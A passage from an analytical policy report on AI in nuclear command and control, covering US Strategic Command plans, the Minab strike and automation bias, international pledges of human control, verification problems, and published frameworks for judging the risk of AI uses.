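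Other requirements would make checking harder. The program would update its models of weapons in real time, and the Unit favours companies that can keep retraining their software while it is in use. A program that keeps changing cannot build up a long error-free record for any one version. The Unit also favours companies that can generate or use synthetic data. This is understandable because real attacks are so rare, but it is unclear how closely the invented attacks resemble real ones.

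The program is also expected to receive little data, normally 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly what one stream of high-definition video uses, with bursts of up to about five gigabytes a minute. That suggests it would usually receive reports already processed by other systems, not the raw output of many sensors. If so, it could not do what American officers did in November 1979, when they checked the direct feeds from satellites and radars instead of relying on NORAD's processed display.

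### What Strategic Command has said

Defence against hackers has the firmest official support of any modern AI use in nuclear command. In his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, Cotton said AI should help staff detect attempted intrusions and respond in time. Congress had also ordered a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, led by Strategic Command, to improve monitoring from individual sites and platforms up to the whole network. Cotton did not say how much of the pilot used AI. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote that work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command was continuing.

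A program that only warns of an intrusion is fairly safe, because a false alarm usually just wastes a technician's time. The risk is greater if the program can also respond on its own. It could cut off a radio link that it had wrongly identified as compromised by an enemy, and stop a genuine order from getting through.

Cotton also wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), which suggests that modern AI did not yet run throughout the system. He added that his command needed data scientists, and listed new documents setting out what future equipment must do. Strategic Command had published three in the past year and expected to publish six more.

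Cotton had given a better idea of what he wanted in two speeches in late 2024, quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). In October he said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". In November he said, as an example, that he would like to give the President options within a couple of minutes of hearing what the President wanted done, rather than a couple of hours. He also wanted quicker reports on intelligence and on the state of his own forces. He denied having, or ever wanting, a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

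Cotton distinguished this planning work from decision-making, but the two are not entirely separate. A President who receives four options in two minutes will probably choose one of them, so software used to select those options has some influence over the decision, even if it never ranks them. Software that only reports how many bombers are ready has much less influence.

Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, has spoken more generally. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions and coordinate autonomous systems with human control. These aims could apply to many systems and don't show that any particular program has entered nuclear command.

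Officers at a 2025 Air Force conference gave more detail about the uses they hoped for. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using past data to plan maintenance and upgrades before equipment failed. Major General Ty Neuman, who oversaw plans and requirements for the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order. He said signals would be going in a hundred directions and a human operator would be unable to tell which were compromised.

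According to TWZ, Neuman then said that a human must stay in the loop to make sure the transmitted data was exactly right. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot judge the routes cannot check the software's choice of route, though the operator might still check the content of the message. Command centres already send a launch order by several routes at once, which is a better safeguard. If the software could add routes but never remove one, a bad choice would matter much less.

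### An allegation about striking first

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes a much stronger claim, that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. It says this is happening through "left of launch" operations, meaning cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes that stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI to support strategic decisions. A 2024 trade report said Rhombus tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Neither the contract nor the tracking work shows that the company's software is used in nuclear command.

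The magazine also reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure is almost useless without knowing what the predictions were about, because surprise invasions are much harder to predict than uneventful days.

The underlying worry deserves more attention than the evidence for this particular claim. A President who believed that software could foresee a nuclear launch might order an attack to prevent it, even if the software was not connected to the launch system. Rhombus officials, describing their own product to Politico, said it once had the opposite effect. When fighting flared between India and Pakistan, they said, it indicated that movements at Pakistani bases were not the nuclear preparations they might have seemed.

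### Is AI already there?

In January 2025 Mineiro stated as fact that AI was already in use across almost all of nuclear command. In September Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into it. Much of the contradiction arises because they were counting different things.

Mineiro was using her broad legal definition of AI. At the CSIS debate she described nuclear command just as broadly, as more than 200 programs from radios to satellites, and she counted even the software that helps design computer chips. Shanahan writes about newer technology, such as computer vision, language models and AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. He also separates command and control, meaning the President's authority and the procedures for using it, from the equipment and networks that put it into effect.

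| Example | Is it AI? | Is it part of nuclear command? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps design a radar's chips | Yes | Only on a very broad count |
| Hand-written rules that combine warning data | Only on a broad definition | Yes |
| Northrop Grumman's filter for missile tracks | Yes | Yes, if the Space Force uses it for nuclear warning |
| The Defense Innovation Unit's planned program | Yes | It depends where the alerts go |
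| Maven's lists of conventional targets | Yes | No, though the same intelligence may reach nuclear planners |

Chip design and hand-written rules are enough to make Mineiro's claim true, and neither contradicts Shanahan.

Definitions don't fully resolve the problem with Shanahan's sentence, because he wrote about what states *intend*. By then Cotton had told senators, in the testimony Shanahan quotes, about bridging the gap to AI in nuclear systems, and Neuman had said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of nuclear command. Shanahan could reply that network defence and message routing are not direct integration, but Cotton's decision support tools are harder to exclude. His view fits the public evidence about equipment in service better than the evidence about plans. Systems that use hand-written rules are in service, at least one machine-learning program for missile warning has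 been in development, and there is no public evidence of a neural network advising a President on a launch.

### The indirect route

Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. This is reassuring about launch orders but less so about what leaders will believe in a crisis, since planners and intelligence analysts supply much of the information those leaders would act on.

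Shanahan warns mainly about this indirect influence. American doctrine lists "situation monitoring" as a function of nuclear command and defines it to cover possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and important events anywhere in the world. Cotton likewise listed intelligence sources, along with radars and satellites, in the part of the system that detects an attack. Reports from conventional intelligence are therefore a normal input to nuclear decisions.

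Suppose a computer-vision program labels some trucks leaving an adversary's base as "possible missile launchers". An analyst asks a language model to summarise a week of such reports, and the summary leaves out the word "possible". A regional headquarters copies the summary into its assessment. Nuclear planners then read that the adversary is dispersing its missiles. They cannot see that one program identified the trucks and another dropped the word "possible", and nobody has broken a rule against AI in nuclear command.

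A second agency might reach the same conclusion from the same labelled images. The President would then hear that two agencies agreed, although both had relied on one program to label the trucks. A shared fault can undermine two warning sensors in the same way, but here the shared software is several offices away from the people who would need to know about it.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the example, the analyst would disclose the language model's summary but perhaps not the earlier labels, because the analyst might not know where they came from. Shanahan also calls for studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, including the most likely and most dangerous ways this could happen.

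The boundary between conventional and nuclear uses of AI may become harder to see. Cotton described a two-year test of how to plan conventional and nuclear options together, involving seven of the military's major commands. The aim is reasonable, since a President may want an alternative to nuclear weapons. But if the staff preparing the conventional options use AI to choose targets, some of the AI's output could end up in the same briefing as the nuclear options.

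### The war with Iran

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, shows how far AI has entered conventional targeting. Systems that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, helped identify and prioritise thousands of targets, according to CNAS. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. Many people were presumably working in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

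On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials described the findings to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarise Bloomberg's account.

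The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American intelligence databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had shown the changes for years, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

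Officials said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Officials also blamed cuts to the staff who worked to protect civilians and the order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check targets.

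The reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack. A UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That conclusion concerns the strike's legality and does not settle what part the software played.

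If the officials' account is right, people erred more by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that a person or program had checked than by accepting a false statement from Maven. This form of automation bias is hard to detect because the screen shows no mistaken recommendation to question. It could also happen in nuclear command if officers assumed that a program would have marked a doubtful report.

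The same case is also an argument for better software. A program that matched the analyst's observations to the target list might have saved the school. O'Brien wanted AI to give this kind of help with the photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk*. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An outdated database could also have misled planners who had no AI, so the strike doesn't show how much AI added to the danger.

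Minab is evidence for the early part of Shanahan's argument, in which an error survives AI-assisted staff work because people are hurried and trust the system. It doesn't support the later part, because there is no public evidence that a mistaken report from Maven reached American nuclear planners. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war also could not show how a nuclear-armed enemy would react to such a mistake. A country whose conventional and nuclear forces share bases or command posts might mistake an accidental strike on one of these sites for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

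### Russia, China, Britain and France

Public evidence about the other major nuclear powers is much less specific. Saltini, who studied the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by treaty, writes that techniques classed as AI are already integrated into nuclear command. This finding is general and is not tied to a program in a particular country.

Russia's best-documented automation is the Soviet Perimeter system. Its present state is uncertain, so claims that it now uses modern AI have no sound basis.

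The public evidence on China is mainly the sensor-fusion research that Richter and Tom found and the Chinese military's published requests for AI, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Neither shows a system in service. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop asked whether anything China did should change the American analysis at all. It should change little for a warning program, because a Chinese program might affect how much Washington fears being slower, but an American one would still be just as likely to mistake sunlight for a missile.

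Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use. They could keep that promise while using a good deal of AI in warning, intelligence and planning, or none. Even combined with Saltini's general finding, the promise is not enough to say confidently whether either country uses machine learning in its nuclear command.

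## What governments have promised about human control

The British and French promises concern the role of people, so they don't reveal which software the two countries use. The same is true of the other nuclear powers' promises. The commitments also differ in how much of the work they reserve for people. Some cover only a leader's decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover telling the leader what is happening and carrying out the order. Kimball (2026) quotes most of the texts side by side in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, and small differences in wording matter a good deal.

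### Informing, deciding, executing

The United States has made the broadest national promise. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes the work of the warning centres and the staff who brief the President, while "executing" covers sending the order and launching the weapons. The administration repeated the policy in an October 2024 framework on AI and national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024).

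Also in 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised in a joint working paper to maintain "human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action. The promise doesn't mention AI, so it is not clear that the three governments had AI in mind. One advantage of this omission is that the promise applies to both hand-written rules and neural networks, so nobody has to settle what counts as AI before applying it.

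President Biden and President Xi agreed on much less when they met on 16 November 2024. According to the two governments' summaries, the leaders affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This single sentence covers only the decision itself and leaves out informing and executing it, but it was still an important step because it brought in China. India took a similar position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026. Its delegate, Manish Tewari, said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

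The US Congress made it American policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI must not remove the need for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out the President's orders. This means people have to act before a weapon is launched, and not objecting isn't enough. The principle doesn't cover the information on which the President decides.

Russia was slower to put anything in writing. In May 2026 it reported to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states may keep nuclear weapons for the time being and the other members promise never to acquire them. Russia declared that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its top leaders, and called this approach an "immutable constant". All five major nuclear powers have now endorsed human control in some form,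 up from four in 2025.

In its report to the same conference, the United States promised that a human would always be in the loop "for informing and executing" the President's decisions, but left out the earlier words "all actions critical to". This could make the promise stricter, since officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It could also make it looser, since a single person somewhere in the process might now be enough. Or the change may only have been meant to shorten the sentence. The report is better evidence that the Trump administration kept a policy it had inherited and could have dropped.

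The US State Department's political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a set of voluntary guidelines open to any country, became narrower before governments joined it. The early 2023 draft included the full promise of human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. According to Kimball, the version now in force has no such clause. Even his own Arms Control Association was still describing the declaration in November 2024 as if the clause were in it.

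The word "informing" has become more important since 2022. In March 2026 Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told a House committee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped staff analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Kimball quotes the statement as a sign of how fast integration is moving. Correll did not say that AI interprets missile warnings, and his command handles plenty of other data. A promise that covered only the launch decision would not apply to the work he described.

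### A test case

Suppose a country builds a system in which a program takes data from satellites and radars, concludes that an attack is under way, compares the possible responses and recommends one to the leader. No officer examines the data or the conclusion before the leader sees the recommendation. The leader reads and approves it, and crews carry out the order as usual, with two people at each post.

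| Commitment | What it reserves for people | Would the system breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | Yes, unless officials claim that nothing before the President is critical |
| Joint promise by Britain, France and the US, 2022 | Control of, and involvement in, the same kinds of action | Yes, with the same way out |
| US report to the review conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the President's decisions | Probably |
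| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Positive action to execute the decision | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Russian report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Probably not |

A machine could therefore do everything between the sensor and the recommendation without breaking the one promise that China and the United States have made together. That promise requires a human to control the decision, and the leader still would, but it doesn't require the leader to have any way of knowing that the attack is real. China could build this system and keep its promise, but the United States could not, or at least not easily, because it has also made the wider promise.

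The strength of the American promise of human control depends on which actions count as "critical" to informing the President. American missile warning is already semi-automated, and computers choose which signals an officer sees. If every such choice were critical, the United States would have broken its promise on the day it made it. Officials must therefore be drawing a line somewhere between filtering out noise and announcing an attack. They have not published it, and Kimball complains that governments have no agreed definitions. A determined official could gradually narrow the definition until only the President's own choice counted as critical.

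On the same reading, the 2022 policy also applies to Neuman's idea of letting AI choose the route for a launch order. If a bad choice could stop the order from arriving, choosing the route is surely critical to executing it. A person would therefore have to approve the route as well as the message.

Putting one officer back into the test case, with a screen that shows the program's conclusion and a button to confirm it, removes the breach on paper. In practice it may change little, because the officer has four minutes, sees only the program's answer and has watched the program be right for years. The people in the aircraft experiments had more to go on, because they could look at a picture.

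An older idea of what the phrase means is more demanding. The Arms Control Association quotes a description of the human's historical role as being to "verify and analyze the information" that command systems provided, deal with technical problems, and make launch decisions. Verifying a conclusion requires something to compare it with. On this reading, the duty officers of 1979 would count as being in the loop because they could look at the direct feeds from the satellites and radars, but the officer with the button would not. The quoted promises don't require the older reading. A government that meant it could add that the person who confirms a warning must have access to the sensor data.

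### Mexico's resolution

In 2025 Mexico drafted a resolution for the UN General Assembly on AI in nuclear command. The final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that human control and oversight be kept over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments how they put those policies into effect.

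The resolution goes further than any of the national promises because it covers the systems as well as the decision. The program in the test case would probably breach it, since nobody oversees its work before the leader sees the result. Whether the program also "initiates" a decision by recommending one is debatable. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and this one let governments withhold any information they thought would harm their security. Mexico assured the committee that the resolution proposed no new mechanism and would cost nothing.

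Even so, no nuclear power voted for it. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The eight opponents were Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained, since Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

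The opponents gave different reasons. Russia explained its vote in advance, and UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) has an automatic English transcript of the speech. The Russian delegate called the initiative premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. He also thought it counterproductive to separate AI from the wider strategic balance, and wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states.

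The complaint about definitions is a good one, as the test case shows. It applies equally to Russia's own report seven months later, in which a "decisive role" for human judgement could mean almost anything. The speech did not offer a definition, as a government that took the complaint seriously would have done.

France, Britain and the United States voted no. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered by France, they objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They gave no other reason, and in the next sentence they repeated their promise of human control in informing and executing nuclear decisions. So their no votes were not an attempt to keep the option of handing those decisions to a machine.

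The three governments' reason is weak on its own. The resolution does mention opportunities, though only for helping to verify disarmament. Australia made much the same criticism of its balance but voted for it anyway, welcoming the signal it sent about human control and openness. The three governments may have disliked other parts more than they said. The resolution covers whole systems, while their own promise covers only critical actions. It also asks for published doctrine and puts the subject on the agenda for 2026. The agenda paragraph went to a separate vote in the full Assembly and passed by 104 to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. A paragraph warning that AI could malfunction or produce hallucinations also went to a separate vote and passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions.

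The United States objected much more bluntly to a second resolution that autumn, on military AI in general. It had voted for a similar text the year before, but now it warned against "a global governance regime" and said that settling AI's future at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. Only Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia joined it in voting no, so France and Britain were less hostile to UN discussion of military AI than their vote on the nuclear text might suggest.

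### Talks in 2026

That second resolution led to a meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, attended by governments and campaign groups. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such discussion under UN auspices. Kimball calls the result inconclusive. He is more positive about a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña since 2023, but thinks they cover too many subjects to do much about nuclear weapons. The summits also lack support from the United States, Russia and China.

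The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May with no agreed outcome, for the third time running. According to Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions on an "urgent" basis. The final draft only called on them to hold a constructive dialogue. The American delegation said it had proposed talks among several powers on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but Kimball found the offer too vague to judge. The conference's contribution on AI therefore came from the national reports, in which Russia and the United States each described their own policy without having to agree on definitions.

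States without nuclear weapons have continued to ask for human control over them. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference in New York by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). Such calls may make it more embarrassing for a government to abandon human control openly, but they can't do much to stop one from keeping the leader's approval and automating every step before it.

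### Can anyone check?

If the nuclear powers agreed on a precise rule, such as requiring an officer with access to the sensor data to confirm every warning, Lin's objection about hidden and disguised code would still apply. That objection implies that nobody could verify limits on AI. Even inspectors who saw the code would know only what was installed that day.

Promises of human control are much harder to verify than the limits in older arms control, because no satellite can show whether the officer in front of a warning screen is able to overrule it. Kimball proposes a limit of the older kind, a freeze on the number of strategic launchers, meaning long-range missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine missile tubes and bombers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has an estimated 550, including silos it hasn't filled, and Britain and France have about 96 between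 them. Other governments can check such figures largely by satellite.

A rule about people may be no easier to check than a rule about code. Inspectors could watch officers confirm or reject warnings in an exercise, but the government could still bypass those officers in a war. Lin's argument is therefore sound against a treaty that depends on catching cheats. It is weaker against measures meant for governments that don't particularly want to cheat, and there may be several such governments. A leader gains little from secretly giving up the power to question a false alarm, unless they expect to lose the ability to retaliate if the order doesn't go out within minutes.

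Even without verification, declarations can be useful to such governments, mainly at home. An officer who thinks a new program takes over too much from people can point to a public promise, and a legislator can ask whether a budget request is consistent with it. When McGuire first proposed an American commitment in 2021, officials found the idea odd because they couldn't imagine anyone wanting to break it. That is a good time to make a promise, because the government gives up almost nothing by making it. But a promise that gives up so little is weak evidence to other governments, and a small change of wording, like the one in China's 2025 arms control paper, can make it weaker still. Kimball doesn't trust national policies, because they can change, and wants a binding agreement backed by national laws.

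Governments could also tell one another how they keep their promises. The Arms Control Association wants Russia and the United States to resume the strategic stability talks that Washington suspended after the invasion of Ukraine, and to begin similar talks with China. It also favours meetings between unofficial experts, who can discuss awkward subjects without committing anyone. Kimball proposes that each nuclear-armed state report regularly on the AI tools in its command system, and on its precautions, to a standing group of government experts. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on the subject at their Washington summit in September 2026.

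Even modest exchanges could be useful. American officers might explain who reviews a warning before it goes further, what other information that person can see and what happens if two posts disagree. Chinese officers might describe how they handle conflicting satellite and radar reports. Neither side would have to reveal code. Either might lie, and an honest account of a weak procedure could help an attacker. But a planner who hears a detailed, plausible account of the other side's procedure has less reason to imagine that it is fully automatic. Talks might also let Russia help write the definition of human control that it complained was missing.

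Kimball also calls for independent audits but doesn't say who would carry them out. Foreign auditors would face Lin's problem, but domestic auditors wouldn't, because they can hold security clearances and read the code. The GAO's public reports on NORAD's warning computers in the 1980s are a precedent. A domestic audit would do little to reassure a rival, but it would put some pressure on a government to keep its own promise. The auditors would need a standard to apply, which would require a list of the actions that count as "critical".

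The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information between them. This would stop a false alarm from turning into a launch order by itself, but it would not prevent the test case, in which the leader is the person between the two systems and approves what the program recommends. Kimball goes further and proposes that states agree not to use AI to select targets, either in war plans or once nuclear weapons are in use. Using a program to recommend a strike on particular targets would break that agreement whether or not the leader approved the strike.

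Governments could instead change how their forces would respond to a warning, so that a false one does less harm regardless of the software involved. Kimball asks nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Some of these changes would be physical, which avoids much of the verification problem. Warheads in storage take time to mount, and satellites may detect the movement. But this is a far bigger concession than a statement about human control, and in May the five powers would not accept even the word "urgent".

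Tewari told the UN that India was prepared to make its promise not to use nuclear weapons first legally binding through a multilateral arrangement. India has also sponsored a resolution on taking weapons off high alert since 1998, but its own forces have been moving toward higher alert by mounting some warheads on missiles in peacetime.

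## Cautious ways of integrating AI

Even if a command promises to keep humans in control, it still has to decide whether to buy a particular program. Several authors have proposed tests for that decision, mostly based on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would catch it in time. All of them accept using software to predict when a generator will fail, and none wants software to launch missiles, but they disagree about much of the range of uses between these extremes.

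### Six conditions that lower the risk

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin lists six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI less risky:

- The stakes are low. A wrong forecast about a worn part is an inconvenience, and staff can learn from it how the software fails before they rely on it for anything more serious.
- Companies are doing something similar. The armed forces can then borrow their experience and their measures of success, though civilian work never fits military needs exactly.
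- People have time to review the output. Planners who choose targets in peacetime can check every suggestion, but officers choosing them during an attack cannot.
- There is a clear ground truth. Engineers can measure whether software has found a better flight path for a cruise missile, but not whether it has correctly judged an enemy's intentions.
- The AI is separable, so that people and the rest of the system can carry on competently without it.
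- Somebody can contain a failure, by recognising it and correcting it without the AI's help. Lin's example is extreme: a system that launched missiles would be less dangerous if people could disable a missile launched by accident. He does not recommend building one.

Lin warns that the six conditions measure different things and don't fit on a single scale, but he also advises that a use of AI makes more sense the more of them it meets. That advice is hard to reconcile with his warning, because counting the conditions gives them all equal weight. For example, a program that ranked nuclear strikes would still be dangerous if it met every condition except low stakes.

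Lin gives examples but does not score them. The table applies his conditions to five uses. Someone with access to the secret details could reasonably change several entries.

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Communications routing | Missile-track filtering | Prediction of a surprise attack | Recommended strike options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes: an error usually wastes a part or a repair visit | No: a launch order might arrive late or not at all | No: it could hide an attack or invent one | No: a false forecast could prompt a real first strike | No: a bad option could start or widen a nuclear war |
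| Commercial counterpart | Yes: airlines forecast engine repairs | Yes: internet companies reroute traffic automatically | Partly: companies track satellites and debris, but not warheads among decoys | No: business forecasts mostly concern events that happen often | No: no company does anything close to it |
| Time for review | Yes: days or weeks | No: a route may have to change within seconds | No: officers have a few minutes | Partly: weeks for a slow build-up, hours or less for a sudden one | Partly: plenty in peacetime, very little during an attack |
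| Clear ground truth | Yes: a technician can inspect the part | Partly: most stations can confirm receipt, but a hidden submarine may stay silent | Partly: space launches and missile tests supply real cases, but nuclear attacks do not | No: if forces go on alert and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the alert may have deterred the attack | No: the best option is a matter of judgement |
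| Separable | Yes: crews can return to fixed service dates | Yes, if the old routes work without it | Yes, if officers still receive the unfiltered tracks | Yes: analysts can work without it | Yes, if staff can still draft options themselves |
| Failure containable | Yes: backup equipment can take over | Yes, if the message also travels by other routes | Partly: an independent sensor may expose the mistake | Partly: a leader can cancel an alert, but the rival may already have reacted | No: nobody can recall a missile once a leader has acted on the advice |

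Predictive maintenance meets all six conditions, while attack prediction and strike options do worst. Several of the other uses meet some conditions only if they are designed and maintained in a particular way. Routing software, for example, is separable only if the designers keep the old routes working, and a later budget cut could undo that. But engineers can't make a launch order less consequential or supply recordings of a nuclear attack. An official could use the list first to reject uses whose problems no design would fix, and then to write the requirements for the rest.

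Lin also suggests using AI to strengthen human control, a use that most discussions overlook. The US military continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of trouble, such as debt, drug use or security violations. AI could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also check people's identity at a door, for example by the way they walk. In staff screening, people would have time to review the flagged cases, but there is little reliable data on who is actually dangerous. Dangerous insiders are rare, so most of the people flagged would probably be harmless. Officers might also avoid seeking help for a drinking problem if they thought it would get them flagged.

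### A ranking that includes the rival

Lin's six conditions leave out how a rival would react to the software, which he treats as a separate problem. Hruby and Miller (2021) include it in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. They rank uses of AI by benefit, risk and probable effect on strategic stability, and discuss how ready the technology was. Hruby had run one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories and became the US government's under secretary for nuclear security in 2021.

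| Use | Benefit and risk | Effect on stability | Technical readiness in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication (network defence and routing) | Most benefit, least risk | Probably stabilising | Automated cyber defences in use elsewhere since at least 2005 |
| Decision support | Real benefits, risks that need close study | Needs careful thought | Some tools already in use in conventional fighting |
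| Early warning | Real benefits, risks that need close study | Probably helpful with existing sensors, uncertain with new ones | Little real data for training, and no settled way to test |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Some benefit, high risk | Destabilising | Software still struggled to identify objects reliably |
| Automatic retaliation | Highest risk | Most destabilising | Perimeter was the only known example |

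The column on readiness is partly out of date. Software can do far more than it could in 2021, but testing has not caught up. After a workshop in April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) that no existing framework could credibly certify AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command.

Early warning shows why the ranking should account for a rival's reaction. If the United States launched satellites that can follow a hypersonic glider throughout its flight, and added AI that predicts the target, American officers would gain warning time. But Russia says it built such gliders to get past American missile defences, so its officers would see the tracking as preparation for shooting the gliders down. If similar software could also spot mobile launchers getting ready to fire, a country with a small arsenal might adopt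 launch on warning or build more weapons. Hruby and Miller consider the two abilities together potentially very destabilising. This danger grows as the software improves, so testing the software only for errors would not reveal it.

### Where the authors part ways

The sharpest disagreement is about communications. Hruby and Miller put routing in their safest group because a network that recovers quickly from an attack gives leaders less reason to escalate. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because authority might in effect pass to whoever remained connected. Hruby and Miller are comparing the software with a network that an enemy has already damaged, while Hays is comparing it with one in which the right people can still talk to each other. Software that can add routes but not remove them ought to satisfy both.

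Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publications differ on how much is at stake when AI is used for early warning. Some participants in the February 2025 FAS workshop called this use low-stakes, though they had older rule-based software in mind. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists early warning and decision support among uses with "significantly higher stakes" than modelling how warheads age.

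Views differ even more on decision support. Hruby and Miller call it relatively low-risk in their summary. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thought it could present extreme risks. The difference is partly because Hruby and Miller wrote before language models were in wide use and focused mostly on tools that collect and display information. Peters wants language models to help the Pentagon understand escalation, a use that many at the roundtable would probably have questioned.

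Hruby and Miller suggest requiring all such tools to include non-nuclear options in any list of responses. A tool could technically meet this requirement by adding a weak option that no President would choose, so a person would still have to judge whether the non-nuclear options were serious.

A few people cautiously defend using AI to predict an attack. One objection, raised in The New Republic, is that such predictions would draw leaders into striking first. Hruby and Miller describe a more limited use. If satellites had already seen preparations at a launch site, officers could begin assessing an infrared warning from that site at once, and revise their view when the radar data arrived. The prediction would justify an early telephone call, but not an attack. Even so, people would have spent several minutes thinking that missiles were on the way before they saw the radar data, and they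 might take a doubtful track as confirmation.

### Who would test the software

The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment in three parts, to be written jointly by five American government bodies, including Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads. Testers would measure how often a model generates false information, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would observe operators using the model when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would stage attacks on the software to see how well it and its operators performed. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply the assessment jointly.

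Testing tired operators is the best idea in the memo, because we can learn little from the published experiments on automation bias about officers at the end of a night shift. But the memo does not specify what result would count as a pass. It also gives Strategic Command, which wants AI to speed up decisions, a leading role in judging whether the AI is safe.

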